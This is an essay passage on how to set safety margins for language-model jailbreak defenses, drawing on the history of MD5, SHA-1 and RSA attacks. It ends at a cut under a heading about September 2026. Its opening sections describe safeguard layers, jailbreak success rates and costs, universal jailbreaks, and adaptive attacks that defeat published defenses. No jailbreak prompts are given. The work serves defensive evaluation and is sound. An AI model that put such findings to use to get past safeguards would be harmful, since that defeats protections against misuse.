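# Setting safety margins for language model defenses from the history of attack improvement

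## What a robustness result measures and what a safety margin adds

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to answer requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT and Claude each run on one. Some of the answers a model could give would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, so developers add defenses, usually called safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. In red-teaming, the developer or an outside group tests the safeguards by having people attack them or by writing software that does.

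A red-team test reports how the defense fared against the attacks the testers tried, with the effort they spent, on one date. The developer also needs to know how the defense will fare next year. Cryptographers, who design ciphers and digital signatures, have lived with the same gap for decades, and their usual answer is a safety margin: the amount by which a defense's measured strength exceeds the strength needed, kept in reserve against better attacks. Closely related is the discount, the reduction a defender applies to a measured result to estimate what it will be worth at a later date. (Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also writes of a "safety margin", but means the band of harmless requests that its filters block out of caution. That is a different quantity.)

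### The layers of a safeguard

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose safeguards are close to what companies run. The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The developer also runs two classifiers, separate models that sort text into harmful and harmless. One checks each request before it reaches the main model, and the other checks the request and the answer together before the user sees anything. Account monitoring works more slowly. The developer suspends, then warns, then bans a user who keeps sending suspicious requests, and identity checks make it hard to come back under a new name. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates the model and the classifiers against them every 24 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)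 lists much the same layers for a real model: trained refusals, classifiers, offline detection of abuse, and a stricter boundary for accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

A test result depends on which of these layers the testers faced. A result from the bare model, or from a model and its classifiers with unlimited accounts, measures a different defense from the one an outside attacker faces. Clymer and colleagues suggest switching bans off during the main test, telling the red-teamers when they would have lost an account, and adding a time penalty that a separate team has worked out.

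### Percentages, hours, dollars and bits

The most common measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or requests on which an attack gets past the defense. The rate per request can be much higher than the rate per attempt. An attack that works on 1 percent of attempts gets through on about 63 percent of requests if the attacker can try each request 100 times. The rate also depends on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the same attack scored 100 percent when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50 percent when another language model graded the answers, and 42 percent when the researchers read the answers informally themselves.

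Some developers report the refusal rate instead of the attack success rate. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers cannot tell from either percentage how much work went into the attacks that the models did not refuse.

Some robustness results measure the effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts the working time of experts, which ranged from ten minutes for one system to over seven hours for another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend on average to find one jailbreak that works widely. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4.5 in July 2026 was $58, assuming the attacker already had the group's toolkit. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing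 the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that the dollar figures show how hard an attack is to find and should not be read as market prices.

A universal jailbreak is one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyberattacks, but testers set different thresholds. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75 percent of the requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues require a simple procedure that turns any question into an input that gets the same response as unrestricted access would. An attack that succeeds on 80 percent of requests meets the first definition but not the second, so two figures for the cost of a universal jailbreak may rest on different definitions.

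Cryptographers measure security in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the work the best known attack needs, so a cipher has 128 bits of security if that attack takes 2^128 steps, and one bit fewer halves the work. They rate each primitive this way. A primitive is a basic building block such as a cipher, a signature scheme or a hash function (which condenses a file into a short fingerprint). Cost ratios convert directly into bits. In the FAR.AI test, the estimated cost for the two strongest models was more than $14,000, at least 240 times the figure for Grok 4.5, a difference of about eight bits.

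Eight bits is very little by cryptographic standards. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) do not consider a defense secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day. But a bit count also depends on the best known attack, and it falls when someone finds a better one. Cryptographers call a published attack a theoretical break if it beats the claimed security level but takes too many resources to carry out, and they call an attack a practical break if someone has carried it out or could with available money and machines. Years can pass between the two, as they did for the hash function SHA-1, giving users time to switch to something else.

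### What zero successes in 1,000 attempts can show

Suppose that in January a developer collects 1,000 attack prompts, drawn from the ten methods in circulation, and every one fails. If prompts of this kind succeeded at a rate p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^1000. That chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent, so the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that such prompts succeed less than 0.3 percent of the time. Statisticians approximate this bound by dividing three by the number of attempts, a shortcut called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the exact version of the bound for a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If none of those prompts produces a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57 percent, or one in 174.

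Even for those ten methods, the bound gives less assurance than it appears to. An attacker with a success rate of 0.3 percent has a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 independent tries. Prompts written from one template also tend to fail together, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent prompts. Under a standard correction given by Kaur, groups of 25 related prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 inside each group reduce the effective sample to about 29 percent of its nominal size. The developer's 1,000 attempts would then be equivalent to roughly 290 independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 1 percent.

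Now suppose that in June somebody publishes an eleventh method that works on 80 requests out of 100. The January result is still correct, because it limited the success rate only for prompts drawn from the first ten methods. Kaur makes the general argument that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the rate of harm under another, because the harmful cases may lie in a region that the test almost never samples and that attackers almost always use. Limiting the rate of harm from real attacks requires a further assumption that links them to the test's attacks. More attempts with the first ten methods would not remove the need for that assumption, since even 10,000 failures in January would have left the June method just as dangerous.

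In FAR.AI's test, Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 attack variants, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 by an experienced red-teamer, and found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence of robustness, because the same random variants yielded 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. But the variants came from a space of more than 10^8 combinations. If the random draws represent that space fairly, finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 draws is compatible with 0.3 percent of combinations working, which would be 300,000 jailbreaks in a space of 10^8. The researchers also deliberately excluded every method that adapts to the target's responses.

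That omission is a large one. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it faces, and adjusting to the target's responses is one way to incorporate that knowledge. Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. The adaptive attacks had success rates above 90 percent against most of the 12. Trials are also harder to count in adaptive testing. Kaur counts a hundred probes from one expert, each shaped by the reply to the last, as a single trial. If that trial fails, the rule behind the 0.3 percent above excludes only a success rate over 95 percent for campaigns of that kind. To learn more, the tester has to start over with another expert.

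### Drift, jumps and the planning horizon

Attacks improve through drift and jumps. In drift, a known kind of attack gradually takes less time and effort as computers get faster and people refine the method. A jump is a sudden loss of security caused by a new kind of attack, like the eleventh method in the example. A defender can measure drift and extrapolate from it, though the trend may not continue. The defender has much less evidence for predicting jumps, because a defense's test results may stay steady until one occurs.

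How much attack improvement a defense will face depends on the planning horizon, the period over which it must hold before its owner replaces or retests it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommend regular reassessment, because safeguards that are adequate at deployment may not remain so as new jailbreaks develop. Clymer and colleagues use a horizon of one month. Their developer forecasts risk that far ahead and commits to correcting the deployment within that time. They call the month arbitrary, a stand-in for however long a developer would need to notice and fix a problem. The horizon should be at least as long as that reaction time.

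### The margin question

A defense is strong enough today if it satisfies this condition:

*strength measured today ≥ strength needed at the end of the horizon + expected loss through drift + allowance for jumps*

The sum is in bits, so each added bit doubles the cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a year from now a successful attack must still cost $100,000. The defender expects the cost of known attacks to fall by a factor of four (two bits) and wants to survive one new method that cuts it by a further factor of eight (three bits). The total is five bits, or a factor of 32, so today's measured cost has to be $3.2 million.

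The strength that safeguards need depends on the attackers and the harm they could do. Clymer and colleagues estimate it by comparing the time it takes to evade the safeguards with the time a would-be attacker is willing to spend. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. The required strength changes during the horizon, and it rises as models become more capable. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards after assessing that the model might reach a critical level of cyberattack capability. The required strength can also fall. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity uses the example of Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but it would rate zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

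The allowance for jumps is the hardest term to estimate. Some new attacks leave a scheme with no useful strength, and no practical allowance covers those, so the defender needs a replacement ready instead. Defenders can use the historical record to estimate how often this happens and how often a new attack removes only a few bits of strength.

That record would exaggerate the danger if it included only defenses that failed, so the cryptographic cases that follow include AES, the standard cipher, which nobody has broken in practice since its adoption in 2001. AES is a censored observation, meaning that nobody had broken it by the end of the record, so we know only its minimum lifetime. Treating the last day of the record as the day of failure would also make defenses look weaker than they are. The FAR.AI result for Claude Fable 5 is censored too, in dollars instead of years. A universal jailbreak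 by that method probably costs more than $14,000, but the test doesn't show how much more.

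## MD5 and SHA-1: hash functions that weakened over years

Web browsers, software updates and email relied for years on the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers eventually broke both, publishing the costs of their attacks along the way. The record is long enough to compare an old forecast of attack costs with the later costs.

### Hash functions, collisions and signatures

A hash function computes a fixed-length fingerprint of a file, called a hash, which is 128 bits long for MD5 and 160 for SHA-1. There are far more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash. Cryptographers call two files with the same hash a collision, and they consider a hash function secure against collisions if nobody has enough computing power to find one.

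Collisions matter because signature software signs a document's hash, not the document itself. If an attacker makes two documents with the same hash, one harmless and one harmful, and the victim signs the harmless one, the attacker can copy the signature onto the other, where it will be just as valid. Websites face this danger through their certificates, which are statements that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular site. Companies called certification authorities sign these statements, and browsers trust the signatures.

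In an ideal hash function with n-bit hashes, finding a collision (any two files with the same hash) takes about 2^(n/2) tries. Finding a second preimage (another file with the same hash as a given file) takes about 2^n. *Hash functions* (Mironov, 2005) explains the gap with birthdays. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is almost 51 percent, because they form 253 pairs. The chance that at least one of 22 other people shares your birthday is only about 6 percent. MD5 produces 128-bit hashes, so it started with at most 64 bits of security against collisions and 128 against second preimages. SHA-1 produces 160-bit hashes, so it started with at most 80 and 160.

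In a plain collision, the two files begin identically and differ only in random-looking blocks that the attack produces. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker first picks two different beginnings, such as two names, and then computes blocks that make the two hashes match. Chosen-prefix collisions take more computation but are much more useful to a forger.

### MD5: a decade of warnings, then a jump

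Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992. A year later researchers found weaknesses in its compression function, the inner routine that MD5 applies to each block of a file. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin published a free-start collision, which works only if the attacker can choose the function's starting value. MD5 fixes that value, so neither result produced two colliding files, and companies kept deploying MD5. In 2004 the MD5CRK project was still searching for a collision by brute force.

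The project stopped early. In August 2004, *Collisions for Hash Functions MD4, MD5, HAVAL-128 and RIPEMD* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2004) announced collisions for all four functions at once. This was a sudden advance, and the first attack on full MD5 was already practical. By 2008 a personal computer could produce an MD5 collision in seconds. The best plain attack cited in *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) takes the work of about 2^16 evaluations of the compression function, 48 bits below MD5's original strength.

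Plain collisions were hard to exploit, and another four years passed before anyone forged a certificate that browsers would trust. Marc Stevens developed chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 in his 2007 master's thesis. On December 30, 2008, *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) described an attack that used one. The team had bought an ordinary website certificate from a commercial authority after preparing a second certificate with the same hash. The second certificate made its holder a certification authority, so the team could have issued certificates for any bank or shop, and every common browser would have accepted them.

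Hackaday's *25c3 hackers completely break ssl using 200 ps3s* (2008) put the computation at one to two days on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, or about $20,000 of rented time on Amazon's cloud. Of the 30,000 certificates the team collected, 9,000 still used MD5, and a single issuer had signed 97 percent of those. Most of the progress since the 2007 thesis was mathematical. Stevens writes that the same cluster would have needed two months instead of a day with the earlier method, a difference of about six bits. Further improvements soon cut the price of a one-day run on Amazon's machines to $2,000, according to the conference slides *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*.

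In May 2012, researchers found espionage malware called Flame on computers in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update with a forged signature. Stevens had developed a way to detect a collision attack from only one of the two colliding files, and it showed that Flame's makers had used an unpublished chosen-prefix attack on MD5. Published attacks therefore give only an upper limit on the computation that the best-equipped attackers need. Defenders who use published attacks to estimate how quickly attacks improve will likewise miss unpublished advances.

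### SHA-1: twelve years from theory to a collision

The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed SHA-1, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US government cryptographic standards, adopted it in 1995. The security writer Bruce Schneier recommended moving away from SHA-1 because of collisions found in related functions in 2004. *Cryptanalysis of MD5 and SHA* (Schneier, 2004) repeated a saying from inside the NSA: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse."

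In 2005 a team again led by Xiaoyun Wang published a collision attack on SHA-1 that needed about 2^69 evaluations, 11 bits below the 2^80 for brute force. That was still far too much computation to run. SHA-1 mixes each block in 80 steps, and between 2006 and 2011 other teams found collisions for shortened versions with 64, 70, 73 and finally 75 steps. In 2013 Stevens published an attack on the full function that needed an estimated 2^61 evaluations, eight bits below Wang's.

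In October 2015 Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, reported a partial result, a free-start collision covering all 80 steps. It took about ten days on 64 graphics processors (GPUs), which would have cost around $2,000 to rent. From the measured speed they projected that a real collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000. MD5's history was a poor guide to how soon one would come. Jovanovic (2015), in *Collisions w/SHA-1 ~$100,000 TODAY*, pointed out that eight years separated MD5's free-start collision from its first real one, but that nobody knew how to build a real one during that time. For SHA-1 the method already existed, and the first real collision came in under two years.

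Early in 2017 Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. The search took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of GPU time, spread over Google's data centers. Renting machines for the second, more expensive phase would have cost $560,000 at Amazon's list price, or $110,000 for a buyer willing to wait for spare capacity. The researchers were also lucky, since that phase would take about 2.5 times as much work on average.

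In 2020, Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles* reported the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1. They paid $75,600 to rent 900 gaming GPUs for two months, but estimated that repeating the attack at current prices and without idle time could cost about $45,000. A plain collision by the same methods would cost about $11,000. They used their collision to create two keys for PGP, an email encryption system, so that a signature certifying one person's key would also certify a false key in another person's name. They estimated that in 2010, when SHA-1 was the most widely used hash function in the world, a cluster of PlayStations could have run the same attack for a few million dollars if anyone had known how.

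### Walker's forecast against the reported costs

In October 2012 Jesse Walker, who worked at Intel, posted a forecast of these costs to a mailing list, and Schneier (2012), in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, republished it. Cryptographers extrapolate in much the same way to choose key lengths for RSA. Walker's calculation had four steps:

1. An early version of Stevens's attack needed 2^60 SHA-1 evaluations. At 2^14 processor cycles each, a collision would take 2^74 cycles.
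2. A server with four eight-core processors ran about 2^61 cycles in a year, so the attack would take 2^13 server-years.
3. Amazon rented out a server for about $350 a year. With some rounding, the attack would cost $2.77 million in 2012.
4. Computing power would double every 18 months while rents stayed the same, so the cost would fall by a factor of four every three years.

Walker gave figures for 2012, 2015, 2018 and 2021. The table applies the same rule to the other years in which someone reported a cost. The 2025 figures come from *How many RTX 5090 do you need to find a SHA-1 collision* (Romailler, 2025), which scaled the 2020 attack to newer GPUs without running it.

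| Year | Walker's rule | Reported cost of a plain collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million | none |
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000–$120,000 (projection by Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin) |
| 2017 | $275,000 (interpolated) | $110,000 at spot prices for the main phase; about $275,000 with average luck (Stevens and colleagues) |
| 2018 | $173,000 | none |
| 2020 | $69,000 (interpolated) | $11,000 (estimate by Leurent and Peyrin) |
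| 2021 | $43,000 | none |
| 2025 | $6,800 (extrapolated) | $5,500 with purchased GPUs; up to $12,000 rented (Romailler) |

Walker's cost forecast for 2015 was six to nine times too high because it assumed ordinary server processors. The 2015 team's estimate assumed the same attack, Stevens's, but the team had learned to run this kind of search far more cheaply on GPUs.

Better attacks explain most of the fall in the cost of a SHA-1 collision after 2017. With average luck, the main phase of the 2017 attack would have cost about $275,000 at spot prices. Three years later the figure was $11,000, a 25-fold drop, or about 4.6 bits. Leurent and Peyrin compared the two attacks on the same GPU model and found that the work fell from 2^64.7 to 2^61.2. Better attacks therefore account for 3.5 bits, a factor of 11. The remaining 1.1 bits, a factor of a little over two, came from cheaper computing, mostly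 because Leurent and Peyrin rented gaming cards from a small provider instead of using a large cloud company.

By the same figures, a collision in 2020 would have cost about $125,000 without the new techniques, nearly double the $69,000 that Walker's rule gives, because computing costs had fallen more slowly than the rule assumed. But better attacks, which the rule did not account for, cut the cost elevenfold, to below the forecast. Walker had warned that GPUs, custom chips or new cryptanalysis would make the problem more urgent than his estimates implied.

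After 2020 the pattern reversed, and the cost fell more slowly than under Walker's rule. Romailler's estimate uses the 2020 attack unchanged, so only hardware could lower the cost, and it did so only a little. Buying two new GPUs and running them for ten months would cost about half the 2020 price, including electricity, while renting would cost about the same as in 2020. Under Walker's rule, the cost should have fallen tenfold over those five years, and by 2025 the projected cost had caught up with the reported costs. One of Schneier's readers had objected in 2012 that Amazon's prices fell much more slowly than Moore's law implied.

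The forecast was also accurate partly because its errors offset one another. Another reader pointed out that a SHA-1 evaluation took about 2^8 cycles, not 2^14, and the speeds measured for the 2017 collision support this. That mistake made the attack look 64 times too expensive. In the other direction, a third reader thought the server Amazon rented for $350 was about ten times weaker than the one Walker described, and the attack needed much more work on real machines than in theory. The close match in 2017 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence for this way of forecasting.

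A margin of a little over three bits, or a factor of about ten, would have covered the largest error in the table. The browser makers had much less. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla used the forecast to set a January 2017 deadline for rejecting SHA-1 certificates, one year before Schneier expected criminals to be able to afford a collision. At Walker's pace, one year is equivalent to two-thirds of a bit. That margin was gone by the autumn of 2015, when the GPU projection already put the cost of a collision below the $173,000 that Schneier had considered within criminals' reach.

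A three-bit margin would have been enough only because Walker was forecasting after Wang's 2005 attack. The same calculation in 2004, when brute force was the best published attack, would have needed 11 more bits to cover Wang's result. Later improvements were also uneven, with about eight bits gained between 2005 and 2013, another 3.5 by 2020, and none that Romailler could use in 2025. One of Schneier's readers wrote in 2012 that a thousandfold improvement might turn up the next morning and that "SHA-1 gives us no safety margin."

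### From the break to the end of use

MD5 users had hardly any warning counting from the first attack on the full function, because that attack already produced collisions. Counting from the weaknesses of 1993, they had 11 years. For SHA-1, the first published collision came 12 years after Wang's theoretical attack. But an attack also counts as practical if somebody could pay for it, and a government could have paid Walker's price of $2.77 million in 2012, which shortens the interval to about seven years.

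MD5 took longer to retire than the warnings called for. Certification authorities abandoned it within hours of the 2008 presentation, but four years and four months after the first collisions. The Flame malware was exploiting Windows' trust in an MD5 signature at least seven years and nine months after those collisions. In 2017, Stevens and colleagues still pointed to unsolved problems in removing MD5 from signatures.

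NIST advised replacing SHA-1 by 2010, deprecated it in 2011 and prohibited it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, more than three years before the collision. Yet 28.2 percent of certificate signatures used SHA-1 in September 2015. The following month the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets rules for certificates, was preparing to vote on letting authorities issue SHA-1 certificates through 2016. Its members dropped the proposal after the new cost projection came out. Even in December 2016, a participant quoted Walker's figures on the forum's mailing list, and Abalea (2016), in *Posted on behalf of customer*, replied with the lower projection, by then more than a year old.

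For websites, the interval from practical break to retirement was close to zero, because the browsers' deadline fell just before the collision. Other uses of SHA-1 lasted longer. Leurent and Peyrin cite scans from around the beginning of 2020 in which 17 percent of servers for SSH, a remote login system, still signed connections with SHA-1, and 18 percent of top-level internet domains still used it to sign their address records. The interval for these uses was therefore at least three years, and these records don't show when it ended. Leurent and Peyrin attribute the delay to the decade it took anyone to compute a collision, the difficulty of exploiting a plain collision, and the cost of switching. A planning horizon that ends when an attack becomes affordable leaves out these years of replacement.

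### The function that was supposed to fall next

SHA-2, the family of functions that NIST recommended to replace SHA-1, looked like the next to weaken. Mironov wrote that its main members strongly resembled SHA-1, and that the most important difference was a new procedure for feeding each block into the mixing steps. In 2007 NIST opened a competition for a successor, SHA-3. According to the notes beside programmer Valerie Aurora's chart of hash function lifetimes, NIST saw no specific sign of a practical attack on SHA-2 but thought one could do catastrophic damage to digital signatures.

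In 2014 Jerry Leichter, quoted in *BLAKE2* (ianG, 2014), counted 12 years from MD5's publication to its break, 10 years until cryptographers considered SHA-1 weak, and about 13 until SHA-2 came "under suspicion". He concluded that it would be prudent to assume a hash function has a maximum practical life of around 15 years. SHA-2 was published in 2001, so by that estimate it would have lasted until 2016, but Romailler wrote in January 2025 that cryptographers still believed it was resistant to collisions.

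Leichter's rule was meant to be cautious, and replacing SHA-2 in 2016 would have done no harm beyond the expense. The rule failed as a forecast, partly because Leichter counted suspicion of SHA-2 as the end of its life, when that end had not yet been observed (a censored observation). Similarity in design was also a weak guide to security. SHA-1 differs from its predecessor, SHA-0, by a single operation, yet the best attack on SHA-0 takes about 2^33.6 evaluations, about 2^27 times fewer than the best attack on SHA-1.

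Electric Coin Company's February 2017 survey, *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions*, lists 12 functions designed before 2000. Collision attacks faster than brute force had broken nine of them, at least in theory, but none of the nine listed functions from 2000 onward. Its author, Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, suggested that designers might have learned around that time how to resist collisions, but allowed that the record might only be a 17-year pause. SHA-2's survival since then supports the first explanation but doesn't prove it.

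Second-preimage resistance weakened far less, even in functions that lost their collision resistance. Wilcox-O'Hearn found only one widely studied function, the early design Snefru, for which anyone could find second preimages with fewer total resources than brute force, counting memory as well as computation. The best second-preimage attack on MD5 takes about 2^123 steps and an enormous amount of memory, compared with 2^128 steps for brute force. MD5 has therefore lost at most five bits of security against second preimages, but 48 against collisions. Collisions are easier to find because the attacker controls both files and can search for pairs whose differences cancel, whereas a second preimage has to match a file that someone else chose. The margin MD5's users had left in 2008 depended on which attack their system had to withstand, and the authorities still signing certificates with it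 needed collision resistance.

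## RSA: key lengths chosen by extrapolation

Unlike MD5 and SHA-1, which produce hashes of a fixed length, RSA allows its users to add strength as attacks improve. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented this scheme for encryption and signatures in 1977. Each user multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product, N. Anyone who factors N, meaning recovers the two primes, can compute the private key, and nobody knows a better general attack on properly used RSA. Multiplying the primes takes a computer almost no time, but factoring N gets much harder as N grows. Users can therefore add strength by choosing longer primes, though this makes signing and decryption slower.

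The RSA modulus N is much longer in bits than the key's security level, because factoring methods are far faster than guessing. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit RSA key has about 74 bits of security. Choosing a key length therefore requires forecasting how factoring methods and computers will improve over the planning horizon.

### Factoring records from 1977 to 2026

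In his August 1977 *Scientific American* column, Martin Gardner challenged readers to factor a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers coordinated over the internet factored RSA-129 in April 1994, after eight months.

Much of the error was in the magazine's estimate. The inventors' 1978 paper described a faster factoring method, by Richard Schroeppel, and gave a formula for its running time. For a 129-digit number, the formula gives about 23,000 years on one machine doing a million operations per second. The 1994 computation took about 5,000 MIPS-years (one MIPS-year is the work of a machine that runs a million instructions per second for a year). Operations and instructions are not quite the same, so the comparison is rough, but the formula's estimate was too high by a factor of about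 five, and the magazine's by a factor of trillions.

The 1994 team used a method called the quadratic sieve. The number field sieve, which dates from 1990, replaced it in 1996. It has three steps that require heavy computation. The software first selects polynomials suited to N, then sieves for billions of relations, which are pairs of numbers that factor entirely into small primes. Finally, it solves a huge system of equations to combine the relations into two squares whose difference is a multiple of N. These squares usually reveal the factors of N. According to *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996), the first record with the new method took only a fraction of the computer time used for RSA-129, although the number was one digit longer. Every later record in the table used the same algorithm.

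| Date | Number | Length in bits | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1994 | RSA-129 | 426 | about 5,000 MIPS-years |
| April 1996 | RSA-130 | 430 | a fraction of the above |
| August 1999 | RSA-155 | 512 | about 8,000 MIPS-years |
| December 2009 | RSA-768 | 768 | almost 2,000 core-years |
| December 2019 | RSA-240 | 795 | about 900 core-years |
| February 2020 | RSA-250 | 829 | about 2,700 core-years |
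| September 3, 2026 | RSA-260 | 862 | about 13 GPU-years |
| September 19, 2026 | RSA-896 | 896 | about 30 GPU-years |

Some RSA numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors the state of RSA, also lists RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896, among the numbers factored in 2026.

Keys from the 1990s no longer take a large team to factor. According to *Integer factorization records*, the 512-bit factorization of 1999 ran from January to August. A large group collected relations, and a Cray supercomputer spent nine days on the final stages. In September 2026 the newsletter TLDR (2026) linked to an article by Matthew McPherrin, who had factored the RSA keys of a certification authority from the 1990s.

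Cryptographers use these computations to set key lengths. Thomé's *Large-scale computations for PKC* (2024) lists three approaches that can be combined: extrapolating from known computations with a formula for the best attack, simulating a larger attack, and improving the software to show how far it scales. Lenstra and Verheul's rule uses the first.

### The Lenstra–Verheul rule

Arjen Lenstra, one of the organizers of the RSA-129 effort, and Eric Verheul published *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* in 2001. A user of their rule names the year, y, until which a key must hold, and the rule gives the shortest adequate length. It works as follows, with their default values:

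1. The baseline is DES, the US standard cipher of the time, which had a 56-bit key. Lenstra and Verheul took it to be adequate for commercial use in 1982. Breaking it took about 500,000 MIPS-years.
2. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, which adds two-thirds of a bit per year.
3. Attackers' budgets double every ten years, which adds another tenth of a bit per year.
4. Attacks on well-designed symmetric ciphers, in which sender and receiver share one key, do not improve except through cheaper computing.
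5. Factoring methods improve as well. The effort needed to factor a number of any given length halves every 18 months, counting from 1999, when a 512-bit number took about 10,000 MIPS-years in round figures.

The first four assumptions give the length of a symmetric key:

*d(y) = 56 + (y − 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10)*

They also give the amount of work that should be out of an attacker's reach in year y:

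*W(y) = 500,000 × 2^((y − 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10)) MIPS-years*

For RSA, the work of the number field sieve grows roughly in proportion to

*L(N) = exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))*

and the adequate key length is the smallest k for which

*L(2^k) / L(2^512) ≥ (W(y) / 10,000) × 2^(2(y − 1999)/3)*

The left side is how much harder a k-bit number is to factor than a 512-bit one. The right side is how much harder it needs to be, including the allowance for better methods.

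For 2026, 44 years after the baseline, cheaper computing adds 29.3 bits and larger budgets add 4.4, which brings the symmetric key to 89.7 bits, or 90 after rounding up. W is about 7.1 × 10^15 MIPS-years, which is 7.1 × 10^11 times the work of the 1999 factorization. Better methods over the 27 years since then make factoring another 2^18 times easier. The RSA key must therefore be about 1.9 × 10^17 times harder to factor than a 512-bit one, which requires at least 2,236 bits.

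The allowance for better attack methods accounts for a large part of that length. Without it, 1,534 bits would be enough. A similar rule could set the discount for a language model's safeguards, given a baseline and growth rates.

### Two extrapolations against the record

Richard Brent extrapolated the records themselves. In *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms* (2000), he observed that the cube root of the number of digits in the largest factored number had grown in a nearly straight line. Theory gives some reason to expect this, since the cube root of ln N dominates the running time of the number field sieve and computing power had been growing exponentially. His line is

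*year = 13.24 × D^(1/3) + 1928.6*

where D is the number of decimal digits. The table compares both forecasts with the record. The third column gives the last year for which the Lenstra–Verheul rule counts each length as adequate.

| Length in bits | First public factorization | Last adequate year (Lenstra–Verheul) | Gap in years | Year on Brent's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 426 | 1994 | 1982 | 12 | 1995 |
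| 512 | 1999 | 1985 | 14 | 1999 |
| 768 | 2009 | 1994 | 15 | 2009 |
| 829 | 2020 | 1996 | 24 | 2012 |
| 862 | 2026 | 1997 | 29 | 2013 |
| 896 | 2026 | 1998 | 28 | 2014 |
| 1,024 | none by early December 2026 | 2001 | at least 25 | 2018 |

Brent's line predicted the date of the 768-bit factorization to within weeks, ten years in advance. A defender who checked it in 2010 would have had good reason to keep trusting it, but the record then fell behind the line. By September 2026 the line had reached 407 digits, or about 1,350 bits, and factoring a number of that length takes some 60,000 times as much work as factoring RSA-896. The forecast therefore overestimated attackers' progress by about 16 bits of work.

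Lenstra and Verheul were choosing safe lengths, so their dates should come well before the public factorizations. The gap was 12 to 15 years for the first three lengths in the table and then roughly doubled. One reason is that factoring methods improved more slowly than they had assumed. Based on the 1999 baseline, the 829-bit factorization of 2020 would have taken about 370 million MIPS-years without better methods. The rate of improvement Lenstra and Verheul assumed would have cut that by 14 bits. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, put the actual effort at 2,700 core-years. That is about 5.7 million MIPS-years if a 2.1 GHz core counts as 2,100 MIPS. Better methods therefore cut the effort by only six bits, and probably less, because modern cores complete more than one instruction per cycle. At this slower pace, the adequate length for 2026 would be about 1,800 bits instead of 2,236.

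The other reason is money. The public record includes only what somebody bothered to compute, and the company behind the RSA numbers stopped paying prizes long ago. RSA-260 remained unfactored for six years after RSA-250, though Thomé told Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, that factoring it was "certainly feasible" and that he expected it to cost only about three times as much. Lenstra and Verheul assumed a much richer attacker. By the early 2000s cryptographers broadly agreed that a special-purpose machine costing well under a billion dollars could break a 1,024-bit key in a year, which fits the 2001 date in the table fairly well. We can't tell from the public record whether anybody built one.

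Their rule would have retired 2,048-bit keys, still the usual minimum, after 2022. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 3.5 × 10^10 times (35 bits) harder to factor than RSA-896, so the deadline was early by any public measure. An RSA user who followed the rule lost some speed, while one who kept a 512-bit key until someone publicly factored a key of that size had, by the same rule, already been exposed for 14 years.

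### What changed in September 2026

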